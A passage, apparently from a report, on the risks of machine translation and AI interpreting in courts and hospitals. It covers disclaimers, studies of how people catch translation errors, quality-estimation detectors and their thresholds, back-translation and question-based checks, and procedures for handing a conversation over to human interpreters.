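The Judicial Council of California's *Index of Guidance Materials* (2016) contains the best-known model in the courts, a sample disclaimer for websites that use Google Translate. Spulak reproduced it in 2025 as an example for other courts. California revised its web guidance in July 2026, so the criticisms here apply to the 2016 wording.

The disclaimer does some things well. It names the software, warns in ordinary words that using it "can result in mistakes and give you the wrong information", and suggests asking the court, its self-help centre or a lawyer. The council tells courts to have a qualified human translate the disclaimer, and praises Orange County's court for showing its own warning in the reader's language as soon as they turn on Google Translate.

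But the disclaimer is 73 words long, and the first 37 explain only that the site uses Google Translate, so someone who stops halfway misses the warning. It also says that "some of the information" on the site is machine-translated without saying which, so readers can't tell whether to doubt the page they're reading.

A more serious flaw is that the disclaimer ends by telling people to check "if you have questions about your legal case". Someone who reads a fluent translation with the wrong deadline won't have questions, because the page seems to have answered them. The disclaimer also doesn't mention interpreters. The sample web page around it does, but a court that copied only the disclaimer would leave them out. Spulak recommends telling people that they always have the right to ask for a human.

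A spoken notice has to be shorter, because the listener can't go back over it. A hospital might play this recording before the conversation starts:

> A computer can translate for us. It can make mistakes, and we may not notice them. You can have a human interpreter instead, free of charge. The wait is about five minutes. Which do you want? If you choose the computer, you can stop at any time by pointing to this picture.

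The notice is 52 words long in English and takes about 20 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. "We may not notice them" tells the patient that the clerk can't check the translation either. The offer ends with "Which do you want?" because a patient who hasn't understood may politely say yes to "Is that all right?" Patients can stop the app by pointing to the picture, so it doesn't have to recognise the word "stop", but staff still need a way to bring in an interpreter when someone points.

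The hospital would record several versions of the sentence about the wait, so that the clerk can choose the true one. It would also need a version for nights when no interpreter is available, which leaves out the offer and says that staff are still looking for one. If the app saves conversations, the hospital should use a second recording to ask the patient's permission to keep this conversation and to explain that refusing won't affect their care. Details of how to complain can go on a card the patient takes home.

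Some patients will still misunderstand the notice, and a few will point at the phone just to avoid a delay. Before using the notice, the hospital should play it to speakers of each language and ask them what choices it gives them. If several don't mention the interpreter, the wording needs revising, even if the translation is accurate.

### Whether warnings change what people do

A disclaimer is only useful if people can act on it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how ordinary people rely on faulty translations. Their results show what a listener could do with a disclaimer, although they didn't test any.

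The researchers recruited visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and analysed results from 452 of them. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the museum. In each of four rounds, they saw a message in Spanish with an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the place she described. They also rated their confidence and then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

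The translations were correct in the first and last rounds and wrong in the middle two. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to see one kind of error. Some saw awkward English that still pointed to the right picture, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Others saw a change of meaning that didn't affect which picture to choose, and the rest saw one that pointed to the wrong picture. In one misleading example, the Spanish speaker had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation had "write" instead of "step", which suggested a wall of handwritten notes rather than the decorated floor.

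| Visitors' Spanish | Number | Errors they detected | Effect of misleading errors on their choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | All kinds | No significant effect |
| Some | 353 | Awkward English only | Less accurate |
| None | 63 | None | Less accurate |

Surprisingly, people with no Spanish missed even the awkward English, which native English speakers had spotted when the researchers checked their materials. A group counted as detecting errors if it rated faulty translations significantly lower than correct ones, and 63 people split between three conditions is a small sample for finding such a difference. Sample size probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the group of 36 fluent Spanish speakers was even smaller and detected everything.

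Misleading errors had a large effect on people's choices. Xiao and colleagues' statistical model gives a coefficient of −2.18, which means that these errors cut the odds of a correct choice to about a ninth:

e^(−2.18) ≈ 0.11.

For example, someone who would otherwise choose correctly nine times out of ten has odds of 9 to 1. Dividing those odds by nine makes them even, so that person would choose correctly only half the time. Yet the type of error had no significant effect on people's confidence.

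Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who didn't know Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to evaluate them and no other information to rely on. If that is right, a warning that the translation may be wrong doesn't address the main problem. More than 90% of respondents to the CSA survey that the SAFE-AI Task Force cites, most of them interpreters, said they didn't trust interpreting apps, but distrust alone doesn't help someone who has no other way to talk to the doctor.

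The errors visitors had seen had a modest effect on their willingness to use the translator again. They rated it 2.90 out of 5 after misleading errors, 3.00 after errors that changed the meaning harmlessly, and 2.81 after awkward English that hadn't misled anyone. People may therefore become more wary of clumsy translations than of smooth ones that are wrong, though patients need to be more wary of the wrong ones.

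The museum task was easier than a medical appointment in some ways. Visitors could study the original and the translation side by side, and they found out after each round whether they had been misled. Patients hear a sentence once and may never learn that it was wrong. But patients can ask questions and watch the doctor's face, and they might pay closer attention than museum visitors because their own health is at stake.

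*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested disclaimers more directly, on written advice rather than translation. In this small exploratory survey by a school student, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about money, health or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. People rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

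Average ratings of the disclaimer's influence were 3.12 with no disclaimer, 3.23 for small text, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who saw no disclaimer still reported being moderately influenced by it, so the question can't have measured influence very well. The survey is therefore weak evidence that disclaimers fail, and somewhat better evidence that hospitals shouldn't judge a notice by asking patients whether it affected them.

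Todkar also found that some people took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One said the AI seemed aware of its limitations, which made them more confident in the information. A few comments can't establish how common this reaction is, but a polite spoken notice could plausibly also make patients trust a translation more. A hospital could test for this by playing patients translations with deliberate errors, some with the notice and some without, and counting how many people ask for clarification or an interpreter in each case.

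Until someone runs that kind of test in clinics, it is safest to assume that a notice helps people choose between the software and an interpreter but does little to help them find mistakes. Xiao and colleagues say that a separate remedy, feedback on individual translations, has helped users decide whether a translation is safe to share.

### Who is responsible for an error

A disclaimer can shift responsibility for an error to the person least able to spot it. In their disclaimers, Apple tells users to check important information and California tells readers to check with the court. If a patient then takes the wrong dose, the hospital can say it warned him. But he didn't choose or test the software, and he couldn't compare the translation with the doctor's words. In the museum study, people who didn't know the source language couldn't reliably find errors even when they were looking for them.

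But withholding the warning wouldn't help him. He still couldn't find the mistake, and he might not know he could have had an interpreter. He also knows things the hospital doesn't, such as whether he speaks a regional dialect or would rather not discuss a subject in front of a human interpreter. He needs the information to choose, and the hospital can give it to him without making him responsible for the translation.

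The hospital's notice should offer the patient an interpreter, which leaves the hospital responsible for providing one. It shouldn't ask him to check that the translation is correct, because he can't. For the same reason, a consent form shouldn't include a promise not to hold the hospital liable for translation errors. Spulak recommends that using a court's grievance procedure, or failing to use it, never limit a person's other rights, such as the right to sue or appeal.

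The hospital and the developer also have to settle who is responsible for what. Microsoft makes buyers responsible for getting permission for recordings and arranging human review, and says of the transparency note itself, "You bear the risk of using it." Roat tells hospitals to ask vendors who is liable if the AI interprets something wrongly. CoSET (2024), a coalition on sign language technology that works with the SAFE-AI Task Force, includes among its principles that companies should be accountable for errors and harms. A hospital that signs a contract without settling the question may have accepted all of the liability.

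A notice also can't make an unsuitable use acceptable. In 2011, the Justice Department strongly discouraged machine translation "even if a disclaimer is added", according to advice Spulak quotes from a website since suspended. If a hospital wouldn't otherwise let the app explain a blood thinner, adding a warning shouldn't change that decision, because the warning won't correct a mistranslated dose.

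## Detecting errors during the conversation

A doctor who speaks no Vietnamese can check a Vietnamese translation only indirectly. She can read the software's transcript of her words, look at an automatic score for the translation, have the translation turned back into English, or ask the patient to repeat the instruction. Without such checks, she may rely on a bad translation, as visitors did in the museum study.

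Checking a sentence before the software speaks it makes the patient wait longer on every turn, but if the check comes afterwards, the patient may already have nodded and moved on. A direct system often starts speaking before the doctor finishes, so it can't check the whole sentence first.

### Showing speakers their own words

The simplest check is to show speakers the speech recognition program's transcript in their own language. If a door slams and the program misses "even" in "Every morning, even if you don't have a headache", the doctor can notice the missing word and repeat the sentence. Patients who can read can check their own words the same way if the app shows them.

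A transcript doesn't reveal translation errors. The software can transcribe a patient's "pressure" correctly and then translate it as "discomfort", and the patient will see only the correct transcript.

Some apps show the original and the translation together. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with limited knowledge of a language often read the two side by side, and recommends that tools make this easy. A nurse with school Spanish might catch a wrong verb. Even a nurse with no Spanish could notice that "10 mg" has become "100 mg". However, she has to look away from the patient to read the screen.

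### Scoring each translation

Quality estimation software takes the original sentence and its translation, and produces a score without needing a correct translation for comparison. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, describe a common design. A neural network converts the original into a list of numbers, s, that represents its meaning, and converts the translation into a similar list, h. Another network then receives

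[h, s, |h − s|, h × s]

which contains both lists, the differences between them and their products, all calculated number by number. From this it predicts the rating a person would give the translation. Developers train the system on translations that people have already rated, and then someone chooses a threshold. The software flags any translation that scores below it.

An overall quality score can stay high when a translation drops a "not", so some researchers build detectors for critical errors alone. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) gives invented content, wrong names and reversed negatives as typical targets. It examines models small enough to run on the device, which would avoid sending the conversation to another company for checking.

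How well these detectors work depends heavily on the test. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tests several language models on written English–German translations and reports F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its flags that are real. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task scored 0.94 on a curated set of examples, but 0.65 on an older set with subtler changes of meaning, which was the best result of any model on that set. Subtle changes are also the ones a listener is least likely to notice, though newer models may be better at detecting them.

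### Choosing the threshold

To see what a flag would mean in practice, suppose an app translates 1,000 turns, 20 of which contain critical errors. A detector catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the good turns.

Errors caught: 0.70 × 20 = 14

Good turns flagged: 0.10 × 980 = 98

Total flags: 14 + 98 = 112

Errors missed: 20 − 14 = 6

Only one flag in eight is correct, because good turns outnumber bad ones 49 to 1. The same detector would look far better on a test set in which half the translations were wrong, like the curated set that Chopra and colleagues used. Out of 1,000 such translations, it would correctly flag 350 and wrongly flag 50, so seven flags in eight would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a hospital, even though most of the alarms its staff saw would be false.

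Raising the threshold makes the software flag more turns, so it catches more errors but interrupts more good turns. The table adds two more invented settings. The low threshold catches half the errors and flags 3% of good turns, while the high one catches 90% and flags 30%.

| Threshold | Errors caught | Good turns flagged | Total flags | Errors missed | Flags per 20-turn visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
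| Low | 10 | 29 | 39 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 14 | 98 | 112 | 6 | 2.2 |
| High | 18 | 294 | 312 | 2 | 6.2 |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one catches four more errors but adds 69 false alarms, or about 17 for each extra error. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one catches another four errors but adds 196 false alarms, or 49 for each.

Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on what staff do after a flag. If the doctor only has to repeat a sentence, which takes ten seconds, the false alarms add about eight minutes in total, a short delay for catching an error that could injure someone. If staff have to wait five minutes for an interpreter each time, the false alarms add about four hours.

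Staff may also stop paying attention to flags. If a doctor dismisses half of them without looking, real and false alike, the middle setting protects patients from seven errors instead of 14. Better translation could make this problem worse. If the app made only five critical errors in 1,000 turns, the same detector would catch three or four of them and still raise about 100 false alarms. Only about one flag in 30 would be real. Patients would be safer overall, but the doctor would have even less reason to believe a flag.

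A hospital can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing what share of errors the detector catches, and that is hard to measure when errors are rare. If bilingual reviewers checked all 1,000 turns and found that the detector had caught 14 of 20 errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Planting errors in test conversations would give a larger sample, though planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

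### Scoring speech

Most quality estimation software works on text, so in a live conversation it has to compare the translation with an automatic transcript. If speech recognition replaces "ringworm" with a similar-sounding word and the app translates that word correctly, the translation matches the transcript and gets a good score.

Züfle and colleagues tested COMETKiwi, a widely used scorer of translation quality, on English conference talks translated into German and Chinese. They compared its rankings with people's ratings, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Agreement was 32.8 for German and 36.4 for Chinese with human transcripts, but fell to 27.8 and 29.4 with automatic transcripts that had roughly one word error for every four words.

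A scorer that uses the original audio could avoid this problem. It might also detect meaning that a transcript omits, such as the rising voice that makes "You don't have headaches?" a question. Züfle and colleagues tested this ability with nearly 16,000 pairs of translations. In each pair, the speaker's stress, tone or pauses determined which translation was right. Two existing speech-based scorers, BLASER and SpeechQE, did no better, or barely better, than chance. Scorers that the researchers trained themselves also failed to choose the right translation reliably.

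They suggest that the programs that convert speech into numbers may lose the tone of voice, that the scorers tend to judge the translation without using the audio, and that the scorers' training data contains few examples in which tone changes the meaning. A hospital shouldn't assume that a product can catch a misheard tone just because it "listens to the audio".

*HydraQE* (2026), another scorer that works directly from audio, matched human ratings of individual segments more closely than text-based scorers and earlier speech-based ones did. Its developers tuned it on only two language pairs and call for tests on more, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would work for a Tigrinya-speaking patient in a noisy emergency department.

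### Marking the suspect words

Other systems take the same inputs and mark words that may be wrong, often in colors that show how serious each error is. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, built one by prompting GPT-4.1-mini three times. They gave the model the original and the translation to check accuracy, only the translation to check grammar and wording, and the whole translated document to check whether names and terms stay consistent.

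In one example, the accuracy prompt flagged a German translation of a Czech article in which a tradition of making metal files had become a tradition of pilgrims. Checking only the German would probably have missed this, because "tradition of pilgrims" is a natural phrase. A dangerous mistranslation in a clinic may read just as smoothly, so a checker needs to see the original too.

Speech also causes false alarms. In pilot runs, Kim and colleagues' system treated "um" and "uh" in transcripts as translation errors, so they instructed it to ignore hesitations. That makes sense for most conversations, but a long "um" before a patient says she feels safe at home may be worth noticing. The researchers also ranked translation systems separately for each language pair, because the number of errors their checker found varied by language. A hospital that used one threshold for every language could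 therefore get too many flags in some languages and too few in others.

Designers also have to decide how many kinds of error to look for. According to *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), narrow criteria can miss real errors, while very broad ones often flag errors that aren't there. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared many checkers in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* and call this balance a persistent challenge.

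Marked words are most useful to someone who can read them. A doctor who can't read Vietnamese learns from a red word that something may be wrong, but not whether the error affects the dose or only the punctuation. An omission may leave no word in the translation to mark. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) found that Google Translate dropped the name of the antibiotic amoxicillin from an Amharic instruction but kept the dose and the schedule. Marking the missing word in the doctor's English sentence, as the system by Kim and colleagues does, would be more helpful.

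### Translating the output back

In back-translation, the software translates its own output back into the speaker's language. The doctor can compare the result with what she said without knowing Vietnamese, and she can use her medical knowledge to judge whether a difference matters. In one error that Nigatu and colleagues found, "strict non-weight bearing" became "strict weight bearing". A doctor who saw that in the back-translation would know that the patient might walk on an injured leg.

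Back-translation can also expose speech recognition errors that a text-based score would miss, because the doctor compares the result with what she remembers saying, not with the faulty transcript.

But back-translation can hide a mistranslation. Nigatu and colleagues found that "stool", in a sentence about blood in the stool, was translated into Amharic as a small seat. English uses the same word for both, so a back-translation could well restore the original sentence, even if it translated the Amharic correctly. The sports court error from the earlier pilot could be hidden in the same way, because *cancha* can be translated back as "court".

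Translating back can also hide an error when the software makes the same mistake in both directions. Google Translate consistently turned "antibiotic" into "insecticide" in Tigrinya. If a model has learned to treat those words as equivalents, it may turn the Tigrinya for "insecticide" back into "antibiotic", and the doctor will see nothing wrong. Translating back with another company's model would help here if that model had learned the right word, but it wouldn't necessarily help with "stool".

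Translating the output back into the original language can also make a correct translation look wrong. Vietnamese speakers normally say that they "drink" medicine, so a correct translation of "Take one tablet" may come back as "Drink one tablet". A doctor who doesn't know this might reject the translation and reword the instruction in a way that the software translates badly.

A good back-translation can therefore falsely reassure people. Carpuat and colleagues describe an earlier study in which back-translation made people more confident in their translated messages without improving the messages.

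### Asking questions about the content

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed a tool that uses questions to draw attention to changes of meaning. It works on written sentences in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the original into short facts, and another program discards any that don't follow from it.
2. A language model writes questions that the original should answer.
3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation.
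4. The software compares the answers and shows them to the user or combines them into a score.

Suppose a doctor writes "Take one tablet twice a day with food." The software might ask "How often should the patient take the tablet?" If the answer is "twice a day" from her sentence but "twice a week" from the translation, she can see the problem without comparing every word. Ki and colleagues liken the method to the teach-back that doctors use with patients, but here the software answers the questions and nobody checks what the patient understood.

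The tool can miss an error that none of its questions covers, and it generated only three or four questions per passage on average. It also had trouble detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". In a clinic, the difference between "pain" and "severe pain" could affect how soon a doctor sees the patient.

AskQE also depends on back-translation. Ki and colleagues argue that a good translation system is unlikely to hide an error when translating back, and that at worst it will add one and make the tool too cautious. That may often be true, but a competent system can still hide an error when one English word has two meanings, as in the "stool" example.

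In a simulation on biomedical translations, AskQE's decisions to accept or reject a translation matched expert judgments 75.75% of the time. The match was 68.85% for a score that measured how closely the back-translation matched the original, and 63.77% for xCOMET, a conventional quality score. However, AskQE separated natural errors by severity less clearly than planted ones. On its scale from 0 to 1, planted spelling mistakes averaged 0.815 and planted changes of meaning 0.496. Among translations with natural errors, those with only negligible errors averaged 0.736 and those with critical errors 0.688. Because these two averages are so close, any threshold is likely to let through some critical errors or reject many good translations.

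### When checks share a mistake

It's tempting to add a second detector, but the benefit depends on whether the two fail on the same sentences. Suppose a hospital adds another detector with the same accuracy as the one in the invented example, and flags a turn if either detector objects. If they fail independently, they miss

20 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.8 errors

instead of six. But they also wrongly flag about 186 good turns instead of 98. If they have exactly the same blind spots, they still miss all six.

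Checks that use the same model are more likely to miss the same errors. If a model has wrongly learned that the Tigrinya for "insecticide" means "antibiotic", it may make that mistake when it translates the sentence, and again when it scores the translation or answers questions about it. Giving one model several prompts, as Kim and colleagues did, makes it check for different kinds of error but doesn't correct what it has learned wrongly. Even models from different companies can learn the same mistakes from similar training data, or be given the same faulty transcript.

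A hospital should ask the vendor which model performs each check and which errors all the checks miss, because separate catch rates don't provide this information.

### How physicians used scores and back-translations

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these checks help physicians make better decisions. The researchers recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese translations from Google Translate. They deliberately included many sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. Three bilingual physicians had judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

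The participants first decided, without help, whether they would give each translation to a patient, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They judged the same sentences again with help: 35 saw a back-translation from Google Translate, and 30 saw a quality label from a system called COMET-QE.

COMET-QE scores translations from −1 to 1. The researchers labeled translations scoring above 0.101 as consistent with the original, those from 0.072 to 0.101 as keeping most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as missing significant parts. They set these thresholds using 125 other sentences that a bilingual physician had assessed. The middle band covers less than 2% of the scale, so a small change in score could move a translation from the best label to the worst.

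The main measure rewarded physicians for being right and confident, and penalised them for being wrong and confident:

score = average of (+c/5 if right, −c/5 if wrong)

where c is their confidence. Expressed as a percentage, a physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100, and one who was always wrong and fully confident would score −100.

Physicians who saw the quality labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6, a statistically significant gain. Those who saw back-translations went from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not significant. But the back-translation group did much better on the dangerous translations.

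| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Physicians who decided correctly with back-translation | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
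| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The labels improved the overall result because they helped physicians accept the adequate translations (15 of the 28) with more confidence. They were much less useful for dangerous translations. Of the nine that posed a moderate or greater risk, COMET-QE labeled two "consistent" and rated five more as keeping most of the meaning. Only two, including the life-threatening one, received the lowest label.

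This happened partly because COMET-QE estimates general quality, not danger to a patient. Physicians who saw a reassuring label on a bad translation also had no evidence against it, while those who saw the back-translation could spot a strange diagnosis or a garbled dose themselves. Strange wording in the back-translations may also have made them doubt good translations, which would explain why their overall score hardly improved.

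The physicians had more confidence in the labels (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6). A hospital that chose a check based on doctors' preferences could therefore pick the one that was worse at preventing serious harm.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the methods. If the doctor had read back-translations only for sentences that did not get the best label, she would have read 14 instead of 28. Those 14 included seven of the nine risky translations, so the other two would have gone unchecked.

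The experiment used 28 written sentences, one pair of languages and software that is now several years old. The physicians also had to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more willing to hand over an imperfect translation. They could take time over each sentence, whereas a doctor in the middle of a conversation may only glance at a back-translation and would probably catch fewer errors.

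### Comparing four kinds of feedback

A later experiment by Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with newer kinds of feedback. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish whether a Spanish translation of COVID-19 information was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it. The analysis covered 72 people, who each judged 20 sentences. Bilingual annotators had classed half the translations as safe. Nearly all the unsafe ones contained critical errors that the researchers had planted with GPT-4o.

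People judged each translation without help and then again with one of four kinds of feedback:

- error highlights on the Spanish text, from xCOMET-XXL;
- a short written assessment of the translation, from Llama-3 70B;
- a back-translation, from Google Translate;
- a table of AskQE questions and answers, which used Llama-3 70B and Google Translate.

| Feedback | Correct without help | Correct with feedback | Safe translations judged correctly with feedback | Unsafe translations judged correctly with feedback |
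|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| AskQE table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without help, people across all the groups recognised 50.9% of the unsafe translations, about what would be expected by chance. Error highlights barely improved on that, and the gain in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. One participant pointed out that the highlights were useful only to people who already knew Spanish.

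People who used the AskQE table had the best final results, but they had also started with the highest accuracy. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for people who used back-translation, and the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports giving people either a back-translation or a question table, but it doesn't show that the table, the more complicated tool, is better.

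The written assessments helped people recognise about as many unsafe translations as the AskQE tables did, but led them to reject more good ones. People also changed right answers to wrong ones most often with the assessments, in 13.3% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the tables. They still rated the assessments just as helpful, which suggests that an explanation that sounds knowledgeable can persuade someone who can't check it.

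The physicians in the earlier study said they most wanted a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, along with an explanation of where the errors were. The results from Ki and colleagues are a reason to be careful with that request, because people did better when they could compare meanings themselves. A product could still show a simple warning if it also showed the original and the back-translation that led to the warning.

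Even with the best feedback, people approved about 31% of the unsafe translations. That rate would need to be considerably lower before a clinic let staff rely on such a check for medicines or consent. The feedback would also have to be faster. Ki and colleagues report that generating AskQE tables took three minutes and 48 seconds on eight graphics processors. Even if that covers all 20 sentences, it comes to about 11 seconds each, longer than the average delay of the clinical app described earlier. Newer hardware and models could shorten the wait.

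Both experiments tested people who understood the original and had to decide whether to pass on a translation. A patient who hears a translated instruction understands the translation but not the original. Ki and colleagues note that back-translation would not suit such a person, because it produces text in a language they don't know.

### Asking the listener to repeat the message

In a repeat-back check, the doctor asks the patient to explain the instruction in their own words, and the software translates the answer. This check is also necessary with human interpreters, but it's especially useful with software because it can reveal an error from any stage. If the patient says they will take the tablet only when their head hurts, the doctor knows that something went wrong, whether the app misrecognized her speech, the app mistranslated it, or the patient misunderstood a correct translation.

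Asking a patient "Do you understand?" is a poor way to detect errors. Mehandru and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may overestimate how well they understand discharge instructions, especially complicated ones. A patient who has heard a fluent mistranslation can also sincerely say yes. It's better to ask a specific question, such as "When will you take these tablets?" The doctor could explain that she wants to check the app, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

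The patient's answer still goes through the same software, so this check can miss real errors or suggest false ones. Nigatu and colleagues found that Google Translate sometimes changed pounds to kilograms without changing the number. Suppose a doctor tells a heart patient to call if they gain five pounds, and the patient hears "five kilograms", which is more than twice as much. The doctor will catch the mistake if the patient repeats "five kilograms" and the app translates it correctly, but not if the app changes it back to "five pounds".

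Asking for the patient's own words reduces this risk, because the software has to translate a new sentence instead of its own output. If the patient repeats the instruction word for word, the doctor only gets a spoken back-translation. Where possible, the patient should answer without the software, for example by counting out the tablets, pointing to the times on a clock face or showing the doctor on a calendar which day they will come back.

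Repeat-back is harder to use for what the patient tells the doctor. The doctor can say what she has understood and ask whether it's right, but that may not expose a subtle error. If the app has changed "pressure" to "discomfort", a patient who hears "You have discomfort in your chest" may well agree, because pressure is a kind of discomfort. The doctor would have a better chance of learning about the pressure if she asked the patient to show what the feeling is like.

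When an answer doesn't match the instruction, the doctor can't tell whether the app mistranslated the instruction, the patient misunderstood it or the app mistranslated the answer. She can rephrase the instruction once, in shorter sentences, and ask again. If the second answer is also wrong, she should bring in an interpreter, because more attempts with the same app may only add to the confusion.

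## Handing over to a human interpreter

If a doctor rephrases an instruction and still gets an answer that doesn't fit, the doctor needs someone who speaks both languages. Handover means switching from the software to a human interpreter mid-conversation. It works only if somebody notices the problem in time and an interpreter answers the call. Even after a handover, the software's earlier mistakes remain until someone corrects them.

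### What should start a handover

| Trigger | Who can act on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The patient asks for a person | Patient, companion or any member of staff | The app mistranslates the request, or the patient is too polite to make it |
| Someone raises a topic the hospital reserves for interpreters | Staff | The translation makes a symptom sound like small talk |
| Two attempts at the same question fail | Staff or patient | Both sides wrongly believe they have understood |
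| The patient seems distressed or confused | Staff or companion | Staff put it down to pain or tiredness |
| The software gives a translation a low score | The software, or staff who see the score | A fluent mistranslation scores well |

Any one of these should be enough reason to switch to a human interpreter, and whoever notices it should be free to make the switch. A receptionist who has to find a manager first will often carry on with the app. Heldenberg (2026), in *Human Escalation*, argues that staff hesitate to switch when their institution treats switching as an exception, and compares switching to calling in a specialist.

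The exception is a low score, which usually shouldn't trigger a handover by itself. At the middle threshold in the earlier invented example, the software flagged 112 of every 1,000 turns. If the flags fell at random, about 91% of 20-turn visits would contain at least one, so switching at the first flag would give nearly every patient an interpreter. It makes more sense to rephrase after one flag and switch after a second, or to switch immediately if the flagged sentence concerns a medicine.

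Heldenberg, whose company sells AI interpreting, writes that the patient's preference is the most common reason for handing over in practice, but gives no figures. If that is right, how patients make the request matters a lot. LanguageLine says users of its automated interpreter can press 0 or say something like "I need a live interpreter", a feature it calls Interpreter Escalation. Pressing 0 is safer because speech recognition may be what is failing, but the patient has to reach the phone and know which key to press.

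LanguageLine also says that its software can hand over automatically when it detects that a call needs human expertise. The company doesn't explain in its announcement what triggers the handover or how often the software misses a call that needed a person. According to Heldenberg, the patient or the clinician still has to start the switch by hand on most platforms. A hospital that buys the automatic version should therefore train its staff to notice when a call needs a human interpreter and to start the switch without relying on the software.

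Distress is a good reason to switch partly because patients want a person at such moments. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, showed 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients a standard consultation after an operation, interpreted by AI and by a human on video. *AI Medical Interpreter Findings in the NEJM Catalyst Study* (Abramovitch, 2026) reports that patients preferred the human for emotional or high-stakes conversations. Abramovitch co-founded the company that supplied the AI, so the finding runs against the author's commercial interest. However, the study was small and provides little evidence about speakers of other languages.

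*Escalating Concerns in Paediatric Hospital Care*, a 2026 study of families from minority language backgrounds, found that some parents had refused a human interpreter to protect their privacy, particularly when the interpreter came from their own community. Others thought a translation app on their phone was enough. A nurse who wants to switch from an app to an interpreter can explain why and offer a telephone interpreter from another part of the country, who is less likely to know the family.

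### Making the switch

Vendors describe very different handovers. Heldenberg writes that the AI session usually ends, no conversation history transfers, and the patient may have to repeat everything to the interpreter. TTG Translates advertises that a human can join partway through a call without anyone redialling, and that a full transcript is available. In a press release carried by PharmiWeb, *Word360 Launches Wondaa, an AI Interpreter Improving Multilingual Communication Across the NHS* (2026), Word360 promises that staff can "escalate directly to a qualified interpreter" from the Wondaa app. "Directly" could still mean a wait that ranges from ten seconds for Polish to an hour for Tigrinya, so a hospital should ask for connection times by language and what the interpreter sees or hears on joining.

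A hospital could write the procedure like this:

1. Stop the app and play a recording in the patient's language to explain that staff are calling an interpreter.
2. Ask the interpreting service for the patient's language and dialect. If it has nobody, call the next service on a written list.
3. Tell the interpreter who is in the room, what the conversation is for, that software has been translating, and where the trouble began.
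4. Have the interpreter repeat that briefing to the patient, who can then correct it.
5. Ask again about anything that affects a decision.
6. Correct the record, and note the time of the switch and the interpreter's identification number.

In the case of the man whose "pressure" became "discomfort", the doctor might tell the interpreter, "The app has been translating for ten minutes. I think he has some discomfort in his chest, but I'm not sure that's the right word. I understood that he has no allergies." This takes about 15 seconds and marks both facts as doubtful.

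The doctor should then ask the man an open question about his chest. If the doctor asked whether he felt "discomfort" and he agreed, the human interpreter would seem to have confirmed the app's mistake. A transcript can help if it includes the man's own words, because the interpreter can see that he said "pressure", but the app's English version alone would repeat the error.

Repeating the whole conversation would waste time and exhaust the patient. It's enough to recheck whatever someone has already acted on or is about to act on, such as:

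- allergies, current medicines and pregnancy;
- the main symptoms and when they started;
- doses, dates and other numbers;
- answers that turn on a "no" or a "not";
- instructions the patient has received, and anything they have agreed to.

Hospitals already do something similar when relatives interpret. Zuckerberg San Francisco General (2024), a public hospital, lets patients choose a relative to interpret, but under its policy staff should also have a qualified interpreter available to verify technical or sensitive information. The US emergency rule described earlier requires the same kind of check.

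The correction also has to reach people who have left the room. If the triage nurse recorded "discomfort" and put the man in the non-urgent queue, the doctor needs to correct the note and change the man's priority.

### Six hours of interpreting a day

The total amount of work can look deceptively small. Take a hospital, with invented numbers, that uses software for 200 conversations a day. Staff hand over 15% of them, and each handover needs 12 minutes of an interpreter's time:

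200 × 0.15 = 30 handovers

30 × 12 = 360 minutes, or six hours.

One interpreter could not cover all the handovers, even though the total looks like a day's work for one person, because they come in many languages and at all hours, and the patient needs the interpreter immediately.

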